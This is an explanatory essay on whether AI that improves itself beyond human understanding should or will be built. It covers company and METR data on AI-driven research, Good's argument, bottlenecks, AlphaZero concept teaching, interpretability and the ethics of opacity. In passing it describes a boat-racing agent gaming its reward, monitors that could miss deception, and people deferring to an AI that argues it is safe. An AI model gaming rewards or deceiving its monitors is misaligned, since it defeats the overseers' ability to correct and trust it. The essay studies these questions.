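# Self-improving AI beyond human understanding: should it be built, and will it be built regardless?

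## What is self-improving AI, and how close is it?

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that does some or all of the work of building its successors. For decades it was theoretical. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code and running many of the experiments at some of the *frontier companies*, the firms that train the most capable models of their time. The makers of these systems say they do not fully understand them. People therefore ask whether anyone should build AI that improves itself beyond human understanding, and whether someone will.

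Whether self-improving AI should be built and whether it will be built are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Burglars will almost certainly break into houses tonight, but that does not make burglary permissible. Nor does the fact that burglary is wrong help the police predict how many break-ins to expect. Anyone who argues that self-improving AI may as well be built because it will be, or that it won't be built because it must not be, needs a further premise, and that premise is usually the doubtful part.

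Both questions do depend on the same facts, though: what self-improvement consists of, and how much of it is already going on.

### How companies train a model, and what self-improvement adds

A modern AI *model* is a large mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers. *Training* sets those numbers. The company has the model guess each next word in an enormous quantity of text, and after every batch of guesses a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Later the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the numbers are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. All this takes *compute*, which in practice means warehouses of specialised chips running for months. Nobody writes the rules that the model ends up following, so its makers often cannot explain why it produces a given output. A high score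 also doesn't show that a system pursues the goals its makers intended. *Alignment* is the work of getting it to pursue what they, or humanity, intend.

A training run depends on a great deal of human labour. Engineers write the code and keep the chips in use, while researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is a process in which an AI system takes over that labour and designs and builds a better AI system, which then builds an even better one, and so on.

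A system counts as self-improving only if it gets better at making improvements. A chess program that plays itself a million times doesn't qualify, because it gets steadily better at chess but learns nothing about designing chess programs. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference using the term "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. Improver *I*(*k*) uses feedback to turn version *k* of a system into version *k*+1. The system may improve for a long time even if *I* never changes, but the loop is recursive only if *I*(*k*+1) is better at improving the system than *I*(*k*) was.

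Recursive self-improvement (RSI) comes in degrees, depending on how much humans still do. In the weakest form, which could be called assistance, AI speeds up the work of researchers who stay in charge of everything. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that this has gone on for years, since people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. In supervised automation, a much stronger form, AI comes up with the ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and reads the results, and people only approve or refuse. Full RSI involves no people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 research papers and found that nearly all of them fell between the extremes, with an automatic signal judging each change and humans auditing the outcome.

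Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) inconsistently. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some apply it to any process in which AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous one. An announcement of "progress towards RSI" could therefore refer to anything in that range unless the company specifies what it means.

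### Good's argument

The idea that such a loop might run away is older than any system that could attempt it. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, set it out in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
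2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and there would follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

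Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to what people now call *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault, since step 3 is little more than an application of the definition, but step 4 is open to question. A machine that designs better than humans do may still be unable to design something better than itself. Even if it can, each improvement may be harder to make than the last. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if design work keeps producing comparable gains as the machines improve. That is an empirical claim, and he had no evidence about it.

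Step 5 requires the machine to be docile, but nothing earlier in the argument establishes that it would be. This requirement is roughly what researchers now call alignment. Good's version is peculiar because it relies on the machine to tell us how to control it.

In 1965, Good imagined a machine that would surpass people at everything before it began to design better machines. AI companies now have systems that are far better than people at some parts of AI research and worse at others, and they already use these systems for the parts they do well. The loop of AI improving AI has therefore started without ultraintelligence, but this does not show that it will lead to ultraintelligence.

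### What the companies report

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

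The 80 percent figure measures who typed the code, not who decided to write it. The eightfold figure counts lines of code, and Favaro and Clark concede that it almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. It is hard to say by how much. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues that if the new lines are as good as the old ones, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). That is a large assumption, and others at METR disagree with Kwa.

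Anthropic also surveyed its staff. In March 2026, the median of 130 people on its research teams guessed that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because people misjudge their own productivity. A controlled experiment would be better, but METR (2026) found that running one has become difficult because more and more developers decline to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Their absence probably lowered the measured speed-up, so neither method has produced a reliable figure.

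Research progress is harder to measure than code output. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The results can be compared because the task has a fixed goal and a measured running time, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and it does not represent a speed-up of frontier training.

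In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

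That leaves judgment, the choice of what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and asked its models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 percent of the time. Five months earlier, the best model had scored 51 percent. The rise is evidence about the trend, but we can't infer much from the 64 percent alone about whether Claude has better judgment than the people it works with, because Anthropic selected moments when the human had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

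OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, instead measures how often AI agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted in September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November the company published success rates. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46 percent without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 percent to 35 percent. The rates vary widely by type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved watching a training run for problems and at 25 percent of those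 that involved writing the code that serves a finished model.

These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed. As researchers learn what agents do well, they will delegate more of it, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The figures also leave out work that nobody delegates, and in OpenAI's September data, very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

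OpenAI's staff are divided on how long this will last. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers the company interviewed complained that the agents had poor research judgment, and said humans had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

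Anthropic has a similar-sounding measure, by which Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a human supervises. The index weights tasks by how long they would take a human and relies partly on ratings Claude produced, so the 26 percent is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 46 percent.

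### An outside estimate

None of this measures how fast the models themselves are improving, and all of it comes from companies with an interest in the answer. The nearest thing to an independent check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

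The published case rests on an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis yield figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. METR could also count models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that with only the public models, one could still argue for a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

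METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. There was no control group in which Anthropic did the same year's work without Claude. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". In the terms used above, this is mostly assistance, with some supervised automation.

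Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but it leaves the public version with mostly weaker evidence for its conclusion, so readers have to take much of the report on trust.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in assessing whether Anthropic had met the threshold, thought it already had. METR's *Review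 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones, so the statement is partly a forecast. A company could also double its pace, and so meet the threshold, while people still made every important decision.

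### Will the loop run away or stall?

Forecasts differ widely. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent. Cotra thinks that a naive extrapolation from METR's figures implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures: progress stalls, gains compound while humans still set the direction, or AI reaches full recursive self-improvement. They think a stall is unlikely and that the second future is already under way.

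The first reason self-improvement might stall is that bottlenecks limit it. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous but doesn't speed up the last tenth, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. That bottleneck may be temporary, since companies can try to automate review too. A shortage of compute is harder to overcome, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and being smarter doesn't get them those chips any sooner.

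Everything then turns on whether research labour can stand in for compute. Cotra's calculation shows how. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to go twice as fast; Cotra allows for two to three times. Software progress itself needs both labour and compute for experiments, and she assumes that they matter about equally:

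pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed grows with the square of the pace. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times as much labour. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

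The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because such self-reports are unreliable. The square root is also an assumption. It is a case of what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough labour can always make up for missing compute, though each further reduction in compute takes more labour to offset. If the pace instead follows the harmonic mean of the two, which gives more weight to the scarcer input, ten times the labour with the same compute gives 1.8 times the pace, and even infinite labour only doubles it. If METR's doubling is real and mostly due to AI, it is evidence against a limit that tight, but a looser limit that takes effect later would fit the same data.

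There is little direct evidence. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), fitted models of this kind to data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute substituted for each other easily in one version, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

Even with Cotra's more generous function, an explosion is not guaranteed. Suppose software twice as good supplies twice as much AI labour. With compute fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the pace of research by √2, or about 1.4. If each doubling of software takes less than 1.4 times as much research as the last, the doublings come faster and faster, which is Good's step 4. If each takes more than 1.4 times as much, the loop slows down, even if AI does all the work. Growing compute would help but would not remove this condition.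 Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, among other things.

Some formal results concern the limits of self-improvement, but people sometimes cite them for more than they prove. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof within a given system, so the machine may never be able to make some useful rewrites. A related theorem, due to Löb, makes it hard for such a machine to prove that a successor using the same logic is sound. Both obstacles arise when a system must prove that a change will help before making it. AI companies instead train a candidate,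 test it, and keep it if its scores go up, which avoids both obstacles but provides no guarantees.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the output of the one before and found that rare cases dropped out and quality decayed over the generations. This result assumes that little data comes in from outside. The decay need not happen if the training data includes enough real data or is reliably checked. In their survey, Chen and colleagues also find that training on self-generated material works where something outside the model can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and makes models worse where nothing can. They conclude that open-ended self-improvement is still limited by compute, model collapse and the need for outside checks, but admit that they can observe only what the frontier companies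 publish.

Much of AI research can be checked in this way, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the error. But these checks don't determine which questions are worth checking, and both companies say people still do most of that work. Favaro and Clark doubt that this will hold the loop back for long. They argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models may fail at "research taste" for a while and then get good at it, as they have with other skills.

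## What does it mean for an AI to learn beyond human understanding?

If AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, people may understand those successors less and less. "Beyond human understanding" can mean several things, and there is much stronger evidence for some than for others.

A system is *untraced* if nobody has yet worked out how it produces its outputs. It is *untraceable* if the process has too many steps for any person or team to follow in practice, even if each step is easy. It is *ungraspable* if it uses concepts that no human could learn, however long they studied and however well they were taught. Today's frontier models are untraced, and almost certainly untraceable in full detail. This doesn't show that they are ungraspable, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

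### Opacity and where it comes from

*Opacity* is the condition of a system whose makers cannot say why it produces the outputs it does. Philosophers of science were discussing something close to it before large language models existed. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives two definitions:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, everything that bears on whether to trust the result).
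- A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

Ordinary opacity depends on the person and the date, so it may be curable, while essential opacity is not, at least for humans. But a system can be essentially opaque without containing anything conceptually strange. A program that forecasts the weather may do trillions of additions and multiplications. Its programmers could check any one of them by hand, but not all of them in a lifetime. Humphreys' term covers both untraceable and ungraspable systems, so we can't tell which kind a system is just from knowing that it is essentially opaque.

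Essential opacity is also a property of a process, not of the question it answers, so there may be another way to reach the same answer that people can follow. Humphreys grants that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a computer.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: companies and states keep some systems secret, many people lack the technical training to read code, and machine learning is hard to understand because of how it works and the scale at which it operates. Someone refused a bank loan may face all three, but the remedies differ. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are a case of secrecy, which Anthropic could end by publishing the redacted text. An expert adviser can make up for a lack of training. Neither remedy removes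 the opacity that machine learning itself produces, because that affects the company's own engineers too.

### Why the engineers cannot explain the model

Developers can explain the training code they write, but that code doesn't contain what the model later learns. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Jack Clark of Anthropic had used the same image in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025).

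A programmer writes each line of an ordinary program for a reason and can usually tell you what it was. Nobody has a reason like that for the individual numbers in a trained model, because training set each one to a value that, in combination with billions of others, lowered the error.

Engineers can read every number in a model's file, but they can't understand the model just by reading them. Suppose a model uses a hundred billion numbers to produce each word, which takes roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions. A person doing one a second would need more than six thousand years to work through a single word, and would then have a long list of sums but no explanation. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who made a similar point that a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, but nobody would find temperature or turbulence by looking through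 the printout. Understanding the water requires higher-level concepts, and researchers have only some of the concepts they need to understand neural networks.

Pachocki compares the study of these systems to neuroscience, because researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model but have no description of its overall behaviour that they can fully understand. He says that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and that the results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. There is also no satisfactory theory of *generalisation*, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to situations unlike any it trained on. With such a theory, a company might not need a full account of a model's workings, because it could at least predict where the model would go wrong.

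Academic researchers agree with Pachocki and Clark on this point, which makes it less likely that the two are just talking up the mystery of their own products. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey whose contributors come mostly from universities, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

A Chinese reply to Pachocki, 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes must not scare us"), raises a better objection. It argues that people choose the data, the error measure and the optimiser, and can switch the training off, so saying that AI is grown shifts responsibility away from them. The writer adds that we may still be able to control something we can't explain, and accuses Pachocki of passing off a gap in present knowledge as something unknowable in principle.

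Much of this is right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Pachocki's evidence shows only that models are untraced and perhaps untraceable. He doesn't clearly claim more, since he leaves open that researchers might find a theory of generalisation with the help of more powerful AI. But researchers can control the inputs without controlling the result. Clark recalls that OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The boat left the course, kept circling back to the same high-scoring barrel, crashed into walls, caught fire and never finished the race. The researchers had chosen the reward and could have stopped the run at any time, but they learned what behaviour they had rewarded only by watching the boat. Watching was enough because the game was simple and nothing important depended on the outcome.

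People currently know how AI systems are trained but don't understand the systems that training produces. With recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems could also choose the training methods. People may then understand neither the methods nor the resulting systems, unless they can follow the AI's reasons for its choices.

### Conitzer's three levels

How far beyond us might such systems get? In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reports that the suggestions ran from fixing computer vulnerabilities to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks people disagreed so widely because they were picturing different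 outcomes. Setting aside the possibility that the process fizzles out, he distinguishes three levels:

1. The result is a much stronger version of today's AI. It hacks systems and proves theorems with far more ease, but it reaches the physical world only through the interfaces that already exist.
2. The AI acts in the physical world directly. It might run factories of robots and build new ones, but it still reasons in terms that we can understand.
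3. The AI leaves us behind conceptually. We see the world changing and cannot grasp what is happening.

Conitzer illustrates the third level with a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner before its walk, but it can't give useful feedback on the move, and even afterwards it has little idea of what happened. Likewise, even if a third-level AI sincerely wanted our opinion, we couldn't give it useful feedback.

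The levels combine how much the AI does in the physical world with whether we can follow its thinking, though the two can vary separately. Conitzer acknowledges this, mentioning the film *Contact*, in which people build a machine from alien plans without knowing what it will do. An AI that never touched the physical world could put us in the same position. Whether an AI is "beyond human understanding" depends on its thinking, which may already be untraceable at the first level but is ungraspable only at the third.

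Some people hold that human intelligence is universal, meaning that we can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. This view has some merit, because humans have writing, mathematics and instruments, which dogs lack, and have repeatedly used them to understand things for which evolution did not prepare us. If language and mathematics are a threshold that we have crossed and dogs have not, then we can learn little about our own limits from those of dogs.

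Conitzer is less sure, suggesting that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what we can understand intuitively, and that predicting the outcome of every experiment may not be enough. An alien with poor intuitions about ordinary mechanics might predict every experiment correctly yet never think of the wheel. But physicists without good intuitions about quantum mechanics still invented the transistor and the laser. Conitzer could answer that we don't know what inventions we have missed, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle the matter.

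But even if universality is true, it may not help much in practice, because it implies only that we would understand eventually. If a company must decide this month whether to let a system train its successor, an explanation that takes the company's staff ten years to absorb comes too late.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had emerged inside the network during training, even though it had never seen a human game.

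The match between human concepts and a network's representations is incomplete. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65 percent in the deeper layers, where they describe finding "alien representations". Low accuracy shows that our existing concepts fit those layers badly, but it doesn't show that people couldn't learn new ones.

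Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn concepts from AlphaZero. They represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, which defines a direction in the network's internal activity. Multiplying *v* by the activations at some layer, *z*, gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and ranks them. The researchers looked for the simplest *v* for which the score *v*·*z* was higher along the preferred continuation than along inferior ones at every step. This method let them find concepts without specifying them beforehand.

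This produced many candidate concepts, including some that were already familiar and some that applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing a given concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than from its activity on grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

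The pupils were four of the world's best chess players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the published scores are anonymous. Each player attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then attempted new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

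| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it there too, but first used it to attack from another square so that Black would push a pawn. This seemingly pointless detour helps White because the pushed pawn weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen to advantage, a sacrifice that would lose if Black had not pushed the pawn.

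The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also concede that the players may not have learned the particular concepts, since seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted them to look for strange moves in general. They think this is less likely with players who already look for strange moves as part of their job. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to settle the question.

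*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint of the study, concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "not beyond human grasp". That is plausible for the concepts the researchers tested, which they had selected for being teachable. We can't infer how much of AlphaZero's other extra knowledge is teachable, and most people are not world-class at the subject in which an AI surpasses them. Still, the study is a good counterexample to the inference that if nobody understands something, nobody could.

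The players learned the concepts from examples, without an explanation. The researchers admit that their own verbal descriptions may not capture the concepts. A person can apparently learn to use an idea from an opaque system before anyone can say exactly what the idea is.

### Checking without understanding

Sometimes we don't need to understand how a system reached a result, because we can check the result. Mathematics has the clearest cases. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and some mathematicians were uneasy about accepting a proof that no person could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that a *proof assistant* could check.

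A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking. If the kernel is sound, an accepted proof is valid even if it came from an AI system nobody understands and no human can follow the argument. People still have to read the statement of the theorem to make sure the machine proved what they wanted to know, but the statement may be only a few lines long even when the proof is a million.

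This works because mathematicians can say exactly what counts as a correct proof, and because checking each step is mechanical. Few decisions meet both conditions. If an AI system recommends a design for its successor, the people who must approve it need to know whether the successor will act in their interests. Nobody knows how to write that as a formal statement about billions of numbers, so there is nothing for a kernel to check. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, but these don't show that the successor will act in people's interests. Many other decisions, such as which medical treatment to give, depend on facts about the world that no proof can supply, some of which become known only after the decision.

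People would get an argument instead of a proof, and they might accept it for bad reasons. Conitzer worries that people who no longer understand the process will let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman system arguing about a more capable one.

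Tests fall somewhere between proofs and arguments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had Claude agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in a model, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on larger models and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner consider this work comparatively safe to automate because it relies on a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, to determine whether a fix works. But a benchmark for deception covers only the kinds of deception its designers thought of, whereas a proof holds for every case within the scope of its theorem.

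According to the Chinese reply to Pachocki, he wants to use an AI researcher we don't understand to solve the problem of not understanding AI. This fails as a general objection, because we can accept help from a system we don't understand wherever we can check its work. The objection is much stronger where our own judgment is the only check, as is still the case in much of alignment research.

### The state of interpretability in late 2026

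*Interpretability* research tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings. If it succeeded completely, models would no longer be untraced. In their survey, Barez and colleagues credit the field with real progress. Researchers can extract features, patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name. They can also find some of the circuits that carry out particular tasks and intervene on these to change what a model does.

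But the methods only partly explain many behaviours, often stop working when conditions change, and are hard to apply to the largest models. The survey also finds that much of this work assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption that is largely untested.

A single neuron usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers often train a second, simpler network to reproduce the model's internal activity using features that are easier to label, and then study that network instead. But two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods, so finding no mechanism for deception in the simpler network doesn't show that the original has none. Concepts with no human counterpart would make this worse, because a monitor designed to detect thoughts we have labelled would miss the unlabelled ones.

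Two leading interpretability teams no longer treat full understanding of AI models as their main goal. At Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure whether their work helped. Anthropic's team had aimed for years to break models down completely into parts that people could interpret. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published in December, it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The reason Lindsey gives is urgency: the team needs to find out why models have misbehaved and to catch them when they do, and the reasoning that models write out is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Neither team expects full understanding soon enough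 to rely on it, though this doesn't show that it is impossible.

Other researchers are trying to build networks that people can understand from the start, for example by forcing most connections to be zero. Barez and colleagues think this could reduce the need to reverse-engineer finished models. But the systems companies deploy still use conventional, dense designs.

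## Is it wrong to build a system whose decisions nobody can explain?

Researchers are unlikely to explain frontier models fully in the next few years, so any company that builds one then will probably build something opaque. There are three main arguments that this is wrong, at least when the system's decisions matter. First, people who make decisions about others owe them reasons, and nobody can give the reasons for an opaque system's decisions. Second, somebody should answer for the harm a system does, but it is unfair to blame people for harm they could not have foreseen. Third, when a system needs a person's approval, that approval is empty if the person cannot judge the proposal.

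In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias describes a neural network that looks for cancer cells in images of lung biopsies, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Suppose a hospital has a tool like this, and nobody can say why it flags one slide and not another. The hospital tests it on thousands of slides with known diagnoses. The tool misses 1 percent of cancers and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy patients. The hospital's doctors miss 4 percent and raise a false alarm for 3 percent.

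### Reasons for the people affected

Suppose the tool flags a patient, who asks why. Her doctor can tell her how often the tool is right, but not what it found on her slide. Defenders of a right to explanation usually argue that people need more than this to stand up for themselves. Someone who knows why a bank refused her a loan can point out that it got her income wrong, or save more and apply again. According to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related argument about political power: people must be able to know and challenge how those who govern them use it, and opaque systems may make this impossible.

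Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way of getting what people want from it. If the patient wants protection from a wrong diagnosis, for instance, a second biopsy will protect her better than a description of the network. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right. It is hard to know how rare they are, though, because nobody can count the unjustified decisions that only an explanation would have exposed.

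In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues made a different reply, that critics hold machines to a standard people don't meet. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument roughly like this:

1. Opaque AI systems that make decisions are no less transparent than people who make decisions.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.
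3. So the worry is a mistake.

The evidence for step 1 is that people often don't know why they decide as they do. A lender may warm to a well-dressed applicant in the first few seconds and later justify the loan by the applicant's income. Judges try to ignore prejudicial publicity, but research suggests it affects them much as it affects jurors. When we ask people for reasons, we accept a short account of what they believed and wanted, and don't ask what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should give that kind of explanation too. They object only to demands to see the network's inner workings, because such demands could keep useful systems out of fields such as medicine and law.

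Step 2 is weaker. If human decisions are opaque, perhaps we should want more transparency from both people and machines. Hill rejects the argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Doctors and the tool also differ in ways unrelated to opacity. Doctors share a psychology with the rest of us, so we know roughly what mistakes to expect when they are tired or prejudiced, but a network may fail on a slide that no doctor would get wrong. Blind spots also vary from doctor to doctor, whereas the tool has the same ones for every patient.

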